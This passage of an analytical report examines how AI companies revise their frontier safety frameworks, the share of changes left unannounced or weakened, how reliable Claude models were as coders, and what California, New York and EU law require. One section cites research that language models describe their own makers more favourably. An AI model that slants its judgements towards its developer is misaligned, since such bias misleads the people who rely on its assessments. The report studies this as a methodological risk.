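Zhu traced one of these revisions anyway, Anthropic's version 3.0 to 3.1, and found all five material changes in the redline. Without the redline, the strict rate would have been two out of five and the lenient rate one out of five, based on Anthropic's changelog and web page.

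The count of zero is slightly generous. A change described in another kind of account counts as announced only if readers would learn its direction, but a redline shows only the old and new wording. Readers have to work out the direction themselves, which may be easy when "six months" replaces "three months" but is much harder when a company rewrites a technical definition.

xAI has the opposite problem. Zhu found 88 material changes across its four revisions but no account to compare them with, so xAI has no silent revision rate. Counting all 88 as silent would have given it a rate of 100%. That would be defensible, but it would treat a company that explains nothing as if it had written an explanation and left everything out.

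However, leaving the rate undefined makes companies harder to compare. Microsoft published a short changelog and has a strict rate of 0.86, while xAI published no account of its changes and has no rate. A ranking by this measure should put companies without an account in a separate group below the others, because otherwise a company could avoid a bad score by deleting its changelog.

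## What the count found and how far it can be trusted

Companies made 392 material changes in the eight revisions Zhu traced that came with an account of the changes. They clearly announced 140 of these, or just over a third, announced 134 only in part, and did not identify the other 118. The strict silent revision rate, which counts partly announced changes as silent, is 0.64 (252 of 392). The lenient rate, which counts only the unidentified changes, is 0.30 (118 of 392).

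| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
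| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Google DeepMind's latest revision is the only one in which a company clearly announced more than half of its changes. Most of the other differences are too small to support a ranking. Naver's figures are especially rough, because some commitments that look new may have been in its 2024 framework but left out of the English summary. Nobody has made the same count for policies in other regulated industries, so it's unclear whether 0.64 is unusually high.

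For 70% of the changes, the companies said at least where to look, which is enough for a reader who plans to compare the two texts. A reader who relies on the changelog alone would learn what changed in 36% of cases.

Readers usually learned that thresholds had changed, but often not how. Zhu found 60 changes to triggers and thresholds in revisions that came with an account of what had changed. Companies did not fully announce 60% of these changes, including 18% that they left out entirely, the lowest share left out in any of the study's nine categories. Google DeepMind's statement that it had "sharpened" its definitions is therefore fairly typical. For governance, which includes rules about who approves a decision, companies did not fully announce 78% of changes and left out 36% entirely. Zhu didn't test the differences between categories, and some may be due to chance.

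### Which way the promises moved

Direction can be counted for xAI too, since it doesn't depend on what a company announced. Across all twelve traced revisions, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments, and they weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them, or 75%. (The columns in Zhu's main table add up to 307, but the share is the same.)

The count depends partly on the rule that a mixed change, which strengthens a commitment in some ways and weakens it in others, counts as a weakening. Zhu flagged 54 changes as mixed. Even if all of them counted as improvements, companies would have weakened 177 of the 306 commitments, or 58%.

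Anthropic accounts for 103 of the 230 weakenings. It started with the longest list of commitments and has rewritten it twice. Without Anthropic, the share of weakenings falls to 67%, still a clear majority. In three revisions, most of the changes to existing commitments were improvements: Google DeepMind's version 3.1, Meta's version 2, and xAI's revision of December 2025, which changed only four commitments.

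The 75% covers only changes to existing commitments, so it doesn't measure how much the frameworks shrank as a whole. About 230 of the 536 commitments that Zhu traced did not materially change, and companies added 173 new ones, a third of them in Meta's rewrite. Counting these additions, slightly under half of all material changes weakened or removed a commitment. But the count gives every change the same weight, so a new promise to hold a meeting offsets the loss of a promise to pause training. The safest conclusion is that when companies changed an existing commitment, they usually weakened it.

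### Whether weakened promises are harder to spot

Zhu also reports that companies were more often silent about weakened promises than about strengthened ones. The table shows how they announced each kind of change, totaled across the eight revisions with an account.

| Kind of change | Number | Announced | Partially announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 187 | 57 (30%) | 69 (37%) | 61 (33%) |
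| Strengthened | 54 | 26 (48%) | 12 (22%) | 16 (30%) |
| Added | 151 | 57 (38%) | 53 (35%) | 41 (27%) |

Under the strict standard, companies were silent about 130 of the 187 weakenings (70%) and 28 of the 54 strengthenings (52%). If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time (p = 0.022). Under the lenient standard, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.74).

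Companies therefore left weakened promises out of their accounts about as often as strengthened ones, but when they did mention a change, they were vaguer about the promises they weakened. Zhu's headline claim that weakenings are "silent more often" is true only if a vague announcement counts as silence. Vague announcements are still a problem for readers, though a less serious one than omitting the changes altogether.

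Even the milder version depends heavily on one company. Google DeepMind did not fully announce any of its 23 weakenings, but it announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without the company's two revisions, the strict rates are 65% for weakenings (107 of 164) and 59% for strengthenings (22 of 37), a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Zhu points out that the gap is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, but some of those comparisons involve very few cases. In Anthropic's version 3.0, the rates were 77% and 75%, and the second is based on only four strengthened commitments. The pattern is clear for Google DeepMind but only suggestive for the rest.

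### What kind of account helps

Longer accounts were not much better. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 is 358 words long and has the lowest strict rate. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is about forty times as long, yet it left two-thirds of the changes unannounced or only partially announced.

The strict rate was more closely related to the number of separate items in an account than to its length in words. The rank correlations were −0.58 and −0.24, where −1 would mean that the rate always fell as the account grew. But neither correlation is significant by the usual standard, which with only eight revisions requires about 0.74 in either direction.

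Another reason for doubt is that Zhu found a correlation of only −0.13 between the number of items per change and the rate. If listing changes is what helps, the correlation should be stronger, because six items should cover a small revision better than a large one. OpenAI and Microsoft both listed two items for every seven material changes, but OpenAI's strict rate was 0.57 and Microsoft's was 0.86. The content of the items seems to matter at least as much as their number.

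The form of the account made no clear difference either. Companies that explained a revision in prose had a strict rate of 0.70, and those that published a list had 0.61, though the best and worst accounts were both lists. To see whether the gap between the two rates could be chance, Zhu considered all 56 ways of picking three of the eight revisions and calling them "prose". About 13% of these groupings produced a gap at least as large as the real one (p = 0.13).

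The one redline Zhu traced was for Anthropic's version 3.1. Two of the five changes it marked were not clear from the written accounts, which fits the idea that readers need to see individual changes. That rate is lower than for any revision in the table, but with so few changes the 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.77. The example shows that a redline can fill gaps in a written account, but not how large those gaps usually are.

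Accounts did not become more complete after California's frontier AI law took effect on 1 January 2026. The strict rate was 0.60 for the three revisions before that date and 0.67 for the five after it, while the lenient rate rose from 0.23 to 0.35. This is poor evidence that the law made things worse, because the two groups cover different companies. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group. Of the two companies in both groups, Google DeepMind improved and Anthropic got worse. The later group also leaves out the four revisions that Anthropic published with redlines in 2026 and xAI's June revision, which had no account.

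### How stable the coding was

All these figures depend on the codes that Zhu gave to 710 rows of text, and many of those codes changed before they were final. A Claude model made the first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after spot-checking 45 of them and finding one mistake. At that rate, the accepted rows would contain about ten mistakes.

This was optimistic. The same model coded everything three more times, and at least one run differed from Zhu's code on each of 249 rows. After rechecking these rows and comparing them with a further blind coding, Zhu changed 125 announcement codes, including the one for Microsoft's line about "adjusting" its reviews, which Zhu had accepted without checking it individually.

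Most of the corrections were from "silent" to "partially announced". Zhu recoded 84 rows this way, which lowered the lenient rate from 0.53 to 0.30. The strict rate barely changed, because it counts both codes as silence.

| How the changes are counted | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final codes | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Codes before the re-examination | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Whole sections, with one announced change enough to count the section as announced | 0.49 | 0.20 |
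| Whole sections, with a section silent if most of its changes are | 0.58 | Not reported |

Even by the third method, which favours the companies, about half of the 170 sections contained no clearly announced change. Across the methods, the strict rate ranges from a half to two-thirds, and the lenient rate from a fifth to a half.

Zhu then gave a sample of 50 rows to two other Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. To measure how well they agreed with the final codes, Zhu used Krippendorff's alpha:

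α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A Krippendorff's alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two models scored 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the company had announced it. Krippendorff considers 0.667 the minimum for even tentative conclusions. The models matched about 76% of the codes on the announcement question, but chance alone would have produced about 41%.

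Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. Both the strict rate and the gap between weakened and strengthened promises depend on that distinction. The effect on the strict rate was modest, with the two models' codes giving 0.52 and 0.55 for the sample and Zhu's giving 0.58. The paper doesn't report whether the models' codes reproduced the gap.

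The coders agreed much better about the lenient rate, even though that rate had earlier shifted a lot. They matched 94% of Zhu's decisions on whether a change was silent or at least mentioned, probably because Zhu had by then settled how specific a mention has to be. Coders can apply that rule consistently, but a slightly different rule would produce a very different rate.

### Why agreement between models isn't enough

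No human coded any rows independently of Zhu, who also wrote the codebook, proposed the hypothesis and settled the disputes. The corrections mostly made the findings less striking, which counts in Zhu's favour, and the full coding sheet is public. But the only independent checks came from language models, and models often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models. Both conditions applied to Zhu's coders.

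More recent models have the same problem when they grade text against written criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested models from several companies on seven sets of texts that people had rated on ordered scales. In every set, the models agreed with one another more than with the people. The labels "announced", "partially announced" and "silent" also form a rough scale, so Claude models could agree because they share a habit of reading changelogs too generously or too strictly.

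A model from another company might be biased in the opposite direction. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that models differ in the direction of their labelling errors, so a researcher who switches models could unknowingly reverse a study's conclusion.

Results close to the threshold for statistical significance are especially fragile. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the error rate approached 70% when the p-value was near 0.05. Those models are now well out of date, and the more capable of them did better. Still, a result in Zhu's study was similarly fragile. A simple test of the difference between prose accounts and lists gave p = 0.041,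 which many researchers would have reported as a finding, but p = 0.10 after the re-examination.

Baumann and colleagues also found that as few as 100 human labels gave better protection against false positives than 100,000 labels from models. A second person could code 100 of Zhu's rows in a few days, which would probably improve the study more than any further model run.

### Claude as a judge of Anthropic

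Anthropic's two revisions supplied 165 of the 392 changes, and all the model coders were Anthropic's own Claude models. There is some evidence that this could have biased the coding. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek describe their own makers' controversies more favourably than those of other companies. *Value Leakage* (2026) also found a bias towards models' parent companies. It suggests that Claude may have learned some of this bias from its constitution, the document Anthropic uses in training to describe how Claude should behave. The constitution discusses Claude's importance to Anthropic's commercial success.

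In Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4 overwhelmingly matched its own name with positive words and its rivals' names with negative ones. The experiments on companies used GPT and Gemini models, which preferred whichever company they were told had made them, even when this was false. This suggests that the bias of a model used as a coder could depend on whether it identifies as Claude.

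Coding a passage against a fixed rule leaves less room for favouritism than discussing a scandal, and the results don't clearly show any. Anthropic's strict rate is 62%, compared with 66% for the other companies together, and its lenient rate is 24%, compared with 35%. Bias or better changelogs could explain these lower rates. But in the same coding, Anthropic loosened 88% of the existing commitments it changed, compared with 67% for the other companies, and a coder inclined to protect Anthropic would be unlikely to produce that result.

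Any favouritism is more likely to be in the announcement codes. During the re-examination, Zhu moved nine rows from partially announced to announced, mostly because of Anthropic's general explanation of version 3.0. One of these rows covered the dropped promise to delete model weights. Zhu made the final decisions, but only after Claude had disagreed with the earlier codes. Having another company's model code the Anthropic rows would be an easy test for bias.

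### What human reviewers found

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks by hand, and two companies revised theirs during the study. The study's findings broadly match Zhu's. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several promises. For example, it had committed to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but the new text said only that it "may notify" them. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so readers could no longer tell who reviewed its decisions. Stelling and colleagues lowered both companies' scores on the affected criteria.

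This supports Zhu's reading of individual passages, but it isn't entirely independent evidence, because Zhu used cases from Stelling and colleagues' tables to calibrate the coding. It also can't confirm the overall rates, because Stelling and colleagues listed notable weakenings and did not try to count every change. Zhu found 17 weakened commitments in each of these two revisions, but also ten strengthened ones in xAI's and seven in Google DeepMind's.

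Stelling and colleagues also noticed the timing of one change, which a count would miss. xAI's draft framework from February 2025 had specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. Removing a threshold just after a model has passed it is more worrying than removing one that no model is close to, although xAI may have had good reasons and the thresholds were only in a draft.

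Anthropic argued at length for its main decision in version 3.0 but left readers to find most of the consequences themselves. Stelling and colleagues are therefore right to present version 3.0 as a good example of a company explaining a change, and Zhu is also right that Anthropic did not fully announce 58 of the 86 changes.

Stelling and colleagues also caution that a company might simplify its public policy while making its internal procedures stricter, or do the reverse. In both studies, then, a weaker text doesn't prove that the company became less careful.

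### Two explanations for the silence

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. One comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the Challenger disaster, which described how specialisation can stop anyone in an organisation from seeing everything it is doing. In an AI company, the people who planned the main changes might write the changelog without noticing smaller edits by the security or legal teams. Some edits would then go unlisted, but this should happen about as often for good changes as for bad ones.

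The other explanation is that organisations show outsiders a flattering version of themselves. Staff proud of a new safety process will describe it in detail but mention a loosened rule only in general terms. Zhu thinks the results fit this explanation better, because companies were less clear about the promises they weakened.

The evidence seems more evenly balanced than that. Companies omitted a third of their weakenings and nearly a third of their strengthenings, as would be expected if the omissions were accidental. They were vaguer about weakenings, which fits the second explanation, but Google DeepMind accounts for most of that difference. Companies also clearly announced only 38% of their new commitments, compared with 30% of their weakenings, and the share for new commitments should have been higher if they were keen to advertise what they add.

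The vague announcements may also have a more ordinary explanation. A company can loosen many promises through one general decision, such as making its safeguards less prescriptive, and then describe the decision without listing each promise it loosened. That would produce many partially announced weakenings even if the changelog's author wasn't trying to hide them.

None of this shows that a company meant to conceal a change. A company can overlook an edit when it writes its account, and people can describe their own work flatteringly without deciding to mislead anyone. Some of the most controversial changes, such as Meta's new release rule and OpenAI's clause about rivals, were also among the clearest, although these would have been hard to hide. Showing intent would require evidence of how the company wrote its account, such as an earlier draft of the changelog that included the change.

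## What the law requires when a framework changes

The rules on changing a framework mostly concern what a company must publish or file, and by when, so a company can break them without meaning to conceal anything. California's rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's will take effect a year later. The European Union's are in a voluntary code of practice. All three require a company to explain a change, but none requires it to tell the public which commitments changed or in which direction.

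### Thirty days in California

California's law, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), requires only "large frontier developers" to publish a safety framework on their websites and comply with it. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting their affiliates. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and updates to the framework.

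The company must review the framework at least once a year, though it doesn't have to change anything. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. It doesn't have to send either one to the state.

The law doesn't define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out within days of the law's approval. The company is therefore the first to judge whether the duty applies. Under Zhu's test, changing the trigger of a single commitment is enough. But the law refers to a modification of the framework, so a company could argue that one longer testing interval doesn't materially modify a document with dozens of other commitments. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year, but "material modification" isn't one of them. Unless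 legislators define the phrase, a court will probably have to decide what it means.

The law doesn't define "justification" either. In ordinary English, a justification is a reason, and a company can give one without describing the change. Microsoft's changelog line about "adjusting" its reviews, for example, gave a reason but not the new interval. As Zhu puts it, readers need to know what changed as well as why.

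Another problem with the deadline is that a company can apparently use a new version for up to 30 days before anyone outside sees it. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", which could include a version that only employees have read. Anthropic has voluntarily made a stricter promise to publish each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on or before the day it takes effect. SB 53 also doesn't require a company to keep the old version online. Its only record-keeping rule for framework text is that a company that blacks out trade secrets or security details must keep the full text for five years.

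The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. Amendments had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the state legislature. Gallagher doubts that the lower figure deters anyone, and notes that Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annualised revenue in early 2026 (about $1 million every 26 minutes).

One other provision could apply to the wording of a changelog. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

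### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeats California's 30-day duty almost word for word and does not define "material modification".

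New York's framework requirements are very close to California's, but New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California asks only how the company "approaches" it. A company that replaced a numerical threshold with a qualitative one might therefore find the New York wording harder to satisfy. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' requirements as identical.

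New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act gives private individuals no right to sue.

New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law and write rules for it. The Act specifically allows the office to consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks, which would give the state its own dated copies. Until the office imposes that requirement, companies don't have to file their frameworks. They must report critical safety incidents to the office and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. They must also file a statement of their identity, ownership and contact details, and renew it if the ownership of a model changes, but they don't have to renew it if a capability threshold changes.

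### What Europe's regulator receives

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Companies can help show that they meet these duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code requires signatories to add a changelog to their framework for "any update", giving a version number, the date, and "how and why" the framework changed.

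This avoids the American argument over which changes are material. It would also cover replacing a framework under the same label, as Meta did in March 2025. Meta would have needed to add a new version number, a date and a changelog entry.

Signatories must assess their framework at least every 12 months, starting from the release of a model. They must do so sooner if they have reason to believe the framework has become inadequate or that they are failing to follow it. Each assessment must list any failures to follow the framework since the previous assessment, and the reasons for them.

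A signatory must also give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, unredacted access to each update within five business days of confirming it. An update is confirmed once it has the approvals the company's own procedures require. The Office should already have the previous version, so its staff can compare the two and find any change the changelog omits.

The public is entitled to much less. The Code's transparency rule, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, requires signatories to publish only a summary of the framework and its updates, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary. The changelog is part of the full framework, and the rule does not clearly require companies to include it in the summary.

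On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, examine models, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines. Because these powers enforce the Act, a missing changelog would matter mainly as evidence that a company hadn't met its legal duties.

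| Rule | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | A "material modification" | A "material modification" | Any update |
| What the company must produce | The new text and a justification | The new text and a justification | The new text and a changelog of how and why, with a version number and date |
| Who receives it | The public | The public | The AI Office, with a summary for the public if necessary |
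| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days after internal approval |
| Regular review | Every year | Every year | Every 12 months, or sooner with cause |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the European maximum would be €600 million.

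### A deleted number

An invented case shows how the rules would work together. A company's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model completes 50% of a set of simulated cyberattacks. On Monday 1 March 2027, its executives approve a new version that deletes the 50% figure and applies the safeguards to models with "a high level of cyberattack capability". The changelog reads, "We refined our capability definitions to reflect current research." On 10 March, the company releases a model without the stronger safeguards, even though the model completed 60% of the attacks.

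The AI Office must have access to the new version by 8 March. Its staff could find the deleted number in minutes and ask the company to explain it before the release. The company could reply that its changelog described both how the framework changed ("refined") and why ("current research"). Those words explain little, and the Office would have grounds to ask for more, since signatories accept that the Code should be read in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

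In the United States, the company has until 31 March to publish. Someone who checked its website on release day might still find the 50% rule and conclude that the company had just broken it. The company would answer that the new version was already in force. Both states also require a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments and the steps the company took to follow its framework. The report might reveal the new rule, but a summary could easily leave it out.

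| Rules | What a public reader would know after 31 March | What the regulator would have |
|---|---|---|
| California | The new wording, and that the company had "refined" its definitions | The same public documents |
| New York | The same as in California | The same, unless the new office requires companies to send their frameworks |
| EU Code | Perhaps only a summary, which may never have included the number | Both full texts and the changelog |

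A reader who had saved the old page could work out the rest. Anyone else would know that the definitions had changed, but not that one of them used to contain a number. In Zhu's terms, the company partially announced the change, and it may well have complied with all three sets of rules. So it is not too surprising that companies' accounts were no more complete after California's law took effect.

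California's Attorney General could still bring a case. The strongest claim might be that the company misled people about how it manages risk by using the word "refined" when staff knew that the new model would have failed the old test. The company would say that one test is a poor measure of danger and that it chose the word in good faith. The outcome would depend on what employees knew and wrote at the time, which outsiders can't see.

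SB 53 may help here because it forbids companies to retaliate against employees responsible for addressing critical safety risks who report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. Such an employee might have seen an earlier draft of the changelog that described the deletion plainly.

### Enforcement and the federal challenge

xAI made 44 material changes on 30 June 2026 without any account that Zhu could find, which raises the most obvious question about the 30-day duty. If SB 53 covers xAI, and if those changes amount to a material modification of the framework, a justification was due by 30 July. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, and the company may have published an explanation that Zhu's search missed. But a missing justification would be much easier to prove than an inadequate one.

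The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex challenged OpenAI's interpretation of an existing rule, so it didn't test the duty to explain a revision. But it showed how much depends on the Attorney General, because the group itself couldn't ask a court to impose the penalty. Gallagher adds that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model's release.

By early December 2026, the European Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes them as a sequence that starts with demands for documents, backed by fines for incomplete or misleading answers. Comparing two versions of a framework would be a natural early use of this power, but it takes staff time. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter urged it to expand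 the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, warning that the existing staff constantly faced urgent deadlines.

The American laws also face a challenge from the federal government. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Hochul signed the original Act soon after President Trump issued an executive order to limit state regulation of AI. On 20 March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. According to Gallagher, it did not propose replacing them with federal requirements for safety frameworks.

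At the end of that month, Cooley advised that both states' laws would stand until Congress or the courts acted. SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress followed the White House's recommendations without adding a duty of its own, companies could no longer have any legal obligation to show the American public a changed framework. The AI Office would still receive updates from the Code's signatories, but it must keep confidential information secret.

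### Who should write the standard

California and New York penalise companies for breaking promises they wrote themselves. Legislators chose this approach partly because the companies' frameworks already existed. GovAI notes that these frameworks served as a foundation for both laws and for the EU's rules.

The AI policy analyst Dean Ball has defended this approach. As Gallagher summarises the argument, AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so people who understand the technology should take the lead. The history of the frameworks offers some support. If California had copied Anthropic's 2023 policy into law, companies might still have to maintain a sixfold safety buffer that Anthropic no longer thought it could justify, because changing it would have required another act of the legislature.

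Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards but objects to leaving the job to the companies that have to meet them. The laws don't stop a company from weakening a commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

The penalties can encourage companies to weaken their frameworks rather than break them. Suppose a company has promised to test its models every three months and realises it will miss the next deadline. If it misses the test, it has failed to follow its own framework and could owe up to $1 million. If it first changes "three months" to "six months" and publishes the new text with a reason, it has probably done nothing illegal and risks only some criticism if people notice.

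Audits wouldn't have solved this. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 required yearly outside audits from 2030, which the final law omits. Those audits would have checked only whether a company complied with its own protocols, so the company in this example would have passed.

The EU Code gives developers less freedom over content. A framework must describe and justify its risk tiers, outline the safeguards for each, and remain "at least state-of-the-art" after every update. The AI Office could therefore object to a weaker rule even if the company had fully disclosed it. However, the Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, and best practice as what providers of these models accept as best. If the leading companies all loosened the same safeguard, they would lower part of the benchmark.

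Gallagher prefers the model used in American accounting, where an independent nonprofit board, overseen by a federal regulator, writes the rules that public companies must follow. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. No such institution exists yet, and competition could make the private bodies more lenient if developers were free to choose among them.

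Ball's argument is about who should decide what a framework contains, and it gives companies no reason to be vague about their changes. If anything, it strengthens the case for clear disclosure. When the law sets no minimum standard, public criticism is one of the few things that can discourage a company from weakening its promises, and people can only criticise changes they know about.

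## Versioning and changelog rules that would expose moved thresholds

Zhu proposes an "enumeration duty," under which a developer would have to list every material change to a commitment and state its direction, in a form readers could check against the text. Current laws require less, since a company can satisfy them with a reason or a general description. In its compliance framework, Anthropic goes further than California's law by promising a changelog, with justifications, within 30 days of any material update.

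A list of changes would have revealed most of the edits that companies left out or described vaguely. It wouldn't help much if a company replaced a file without changing the version number, took down the old texts or reinterpreted a rule in a system card. The table adds six rules to Zhu's list to cover these cases.

| Rule | A case it would have exposed | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
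| A new identifier for every changed file | Meta's March 2025 edits to version 1.1 | Anthropic's numbered minor versions |
| Permanent public copies, with hashes | Missing texts of Anthropic's compliance framework | Anthropic's page of past RSP versions, without hashes |
| A full redline | xAI's 44 changes in June 2026 | Anthropic, for five of its eight revisions |
| A list of material changes, with direction and reason | Google DeepMind's "sharpened" research threshold | Anthropic's changelog for version 3.4 |
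| A pointer to the new home of any moved commitment | Anthropic's security audits | OpenAI's announcement about persuasion |
| A public log of interpretations | OpenAI's autonomy condition | Anthropic's 2024 account of its replaced test tasks |
| Notice before a change takes effect | Anthropic's insider amendment, eight days before a release | Anthropic's promise to publish by the effective date |

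### Keeping every file

Seven of the twelve developers have replaced a framework file at least once without giving it a new label. Most of them were only correcting mistakes, which a third digit in the version number would be enough to mark. A company could call a file with a fixed typo 1.1.1 and save 1.2 for a changed commitment. The rule should cover every edit, because otherwise the company decides which edits get a new number. Meta may well have regarded its change to the scope of version 1.1 as a correction.

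When a company replaces a document, Zhu's own collection already keeps the old file alongside the new one. An errata file gives the date and reason for any correction to the coding. A separate identifier for each file would also let researchers who score frameworks state exactly which text they scored, as Zhu recommends.

Companies also have to keep old versions of their policies public. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to keep past editions of its Frontier Safety Roadmap online, but for the policy itself it promises only to "maintain the current version". In practice it links to every past version, but it could stop without breaking a commitment.

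A company can easily publish a hash beside each file, but it could later replace both the file and the hash on its own page. It should therefore also send the hash to a regulator or a public archive on the day of publication.

### The redline and the list

A redline may not satisfy the duty "mechanically", as Zhu suggests it would. The duty includes stating the direction of each change, and Zhu's own evidence shows that the redline for Anthropic's version 3.1 didn't always make that clear. Readers need the list to find the edits that matter, and the redline to check that the company hasn't left any out.

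The last line of the changelog in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), "Other edits and additions for clarity and transparency", shows why they need both. The previous version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), said the company also used other kinds of monitoring "as appropriate", such as automated monitoring of a model's written-out reasoning. The 2026 framework has no such sentence, although it adds more detail about how Microsoft responds to incidents.

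It's debatable whether this deletion is material, because Microsoft had introduced the example with "including for example", which combines two phrases that Zhu treats differently. But people can't debate a deletion they don't know about, and nobody would guess it from a line about clarity. A company should therefore leave out catch-all lines like this one, or state that none of the remaining edits changes a commitment.

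One item in Anthropic's changelog for version 3.4 comes close to what a good changelog needs. It gives the old rule, the new rule and the reason, so readers can see that the change loosens the commitment. Anthropic used to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, because some of the information is sensitive enough to need tighter handling as the company grows.

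When a policy is completely rewritten, a redline is mostly crossed-out text followed by new text. The company should then add a table with one row for each old commitment, showing where it appears in the new version or that it was removed. The table for Anthropic's version 3.0 would have had 69 rows, by Zhu's count.

### Moved commitments and private readings

A pointer to a moved commitment should link to the exact passage in the new document and list anything the company dropped in the move. If Anthropic had done this for its security audit commitment, it would have had to put the detailed 2025 promise next to the shorter one in the compliance framework, and anyone could have seen the difference.

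Interpretations need their own log because they change what a rule requires without changing the text. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that if the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, it would follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and "aim to clarify the ambiguity in the next policy update". In version 3.4, the officer still makes judgement calls on interpretation, but Anthropic no longer says it will aim to clarify ambiguities.

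Even with that promise, readers would have had to wait for the next version, which can take months. A log entry could appear within days. It should record the date, the passage, the company's interpretation of it, the models affected, and whether staff had already seen those models' test results. For OpenAI's note on autonomy, that last detail would have mattered most, because OpenAI published the note together with the results.

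### How much notice

Anthropic has loosened its rule about notice. In version 2.2 of its policy, it promised to publish a new text "before any changes take effect", while version 3.4 also allows it to publish on the day they take effect. The difference is small, but it removes the only guarantee that outsiders would see a change before it applied.

A workable rule would require 30 days' notice for any change that weakens a commitment and no notice for a change that strengthens one. Under that rule, Anthropic's insider amendment would have taken effect three weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4 instead of eight days before it.

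### A model entry for Microsoft's review

The entry below rewrites Microsoft's changelog line about "adjusting" its review schedule into a form readers could use. It shortens the two quotations, which a real entry would give in full.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | February 2026, replacing version 1 (February 2025) |
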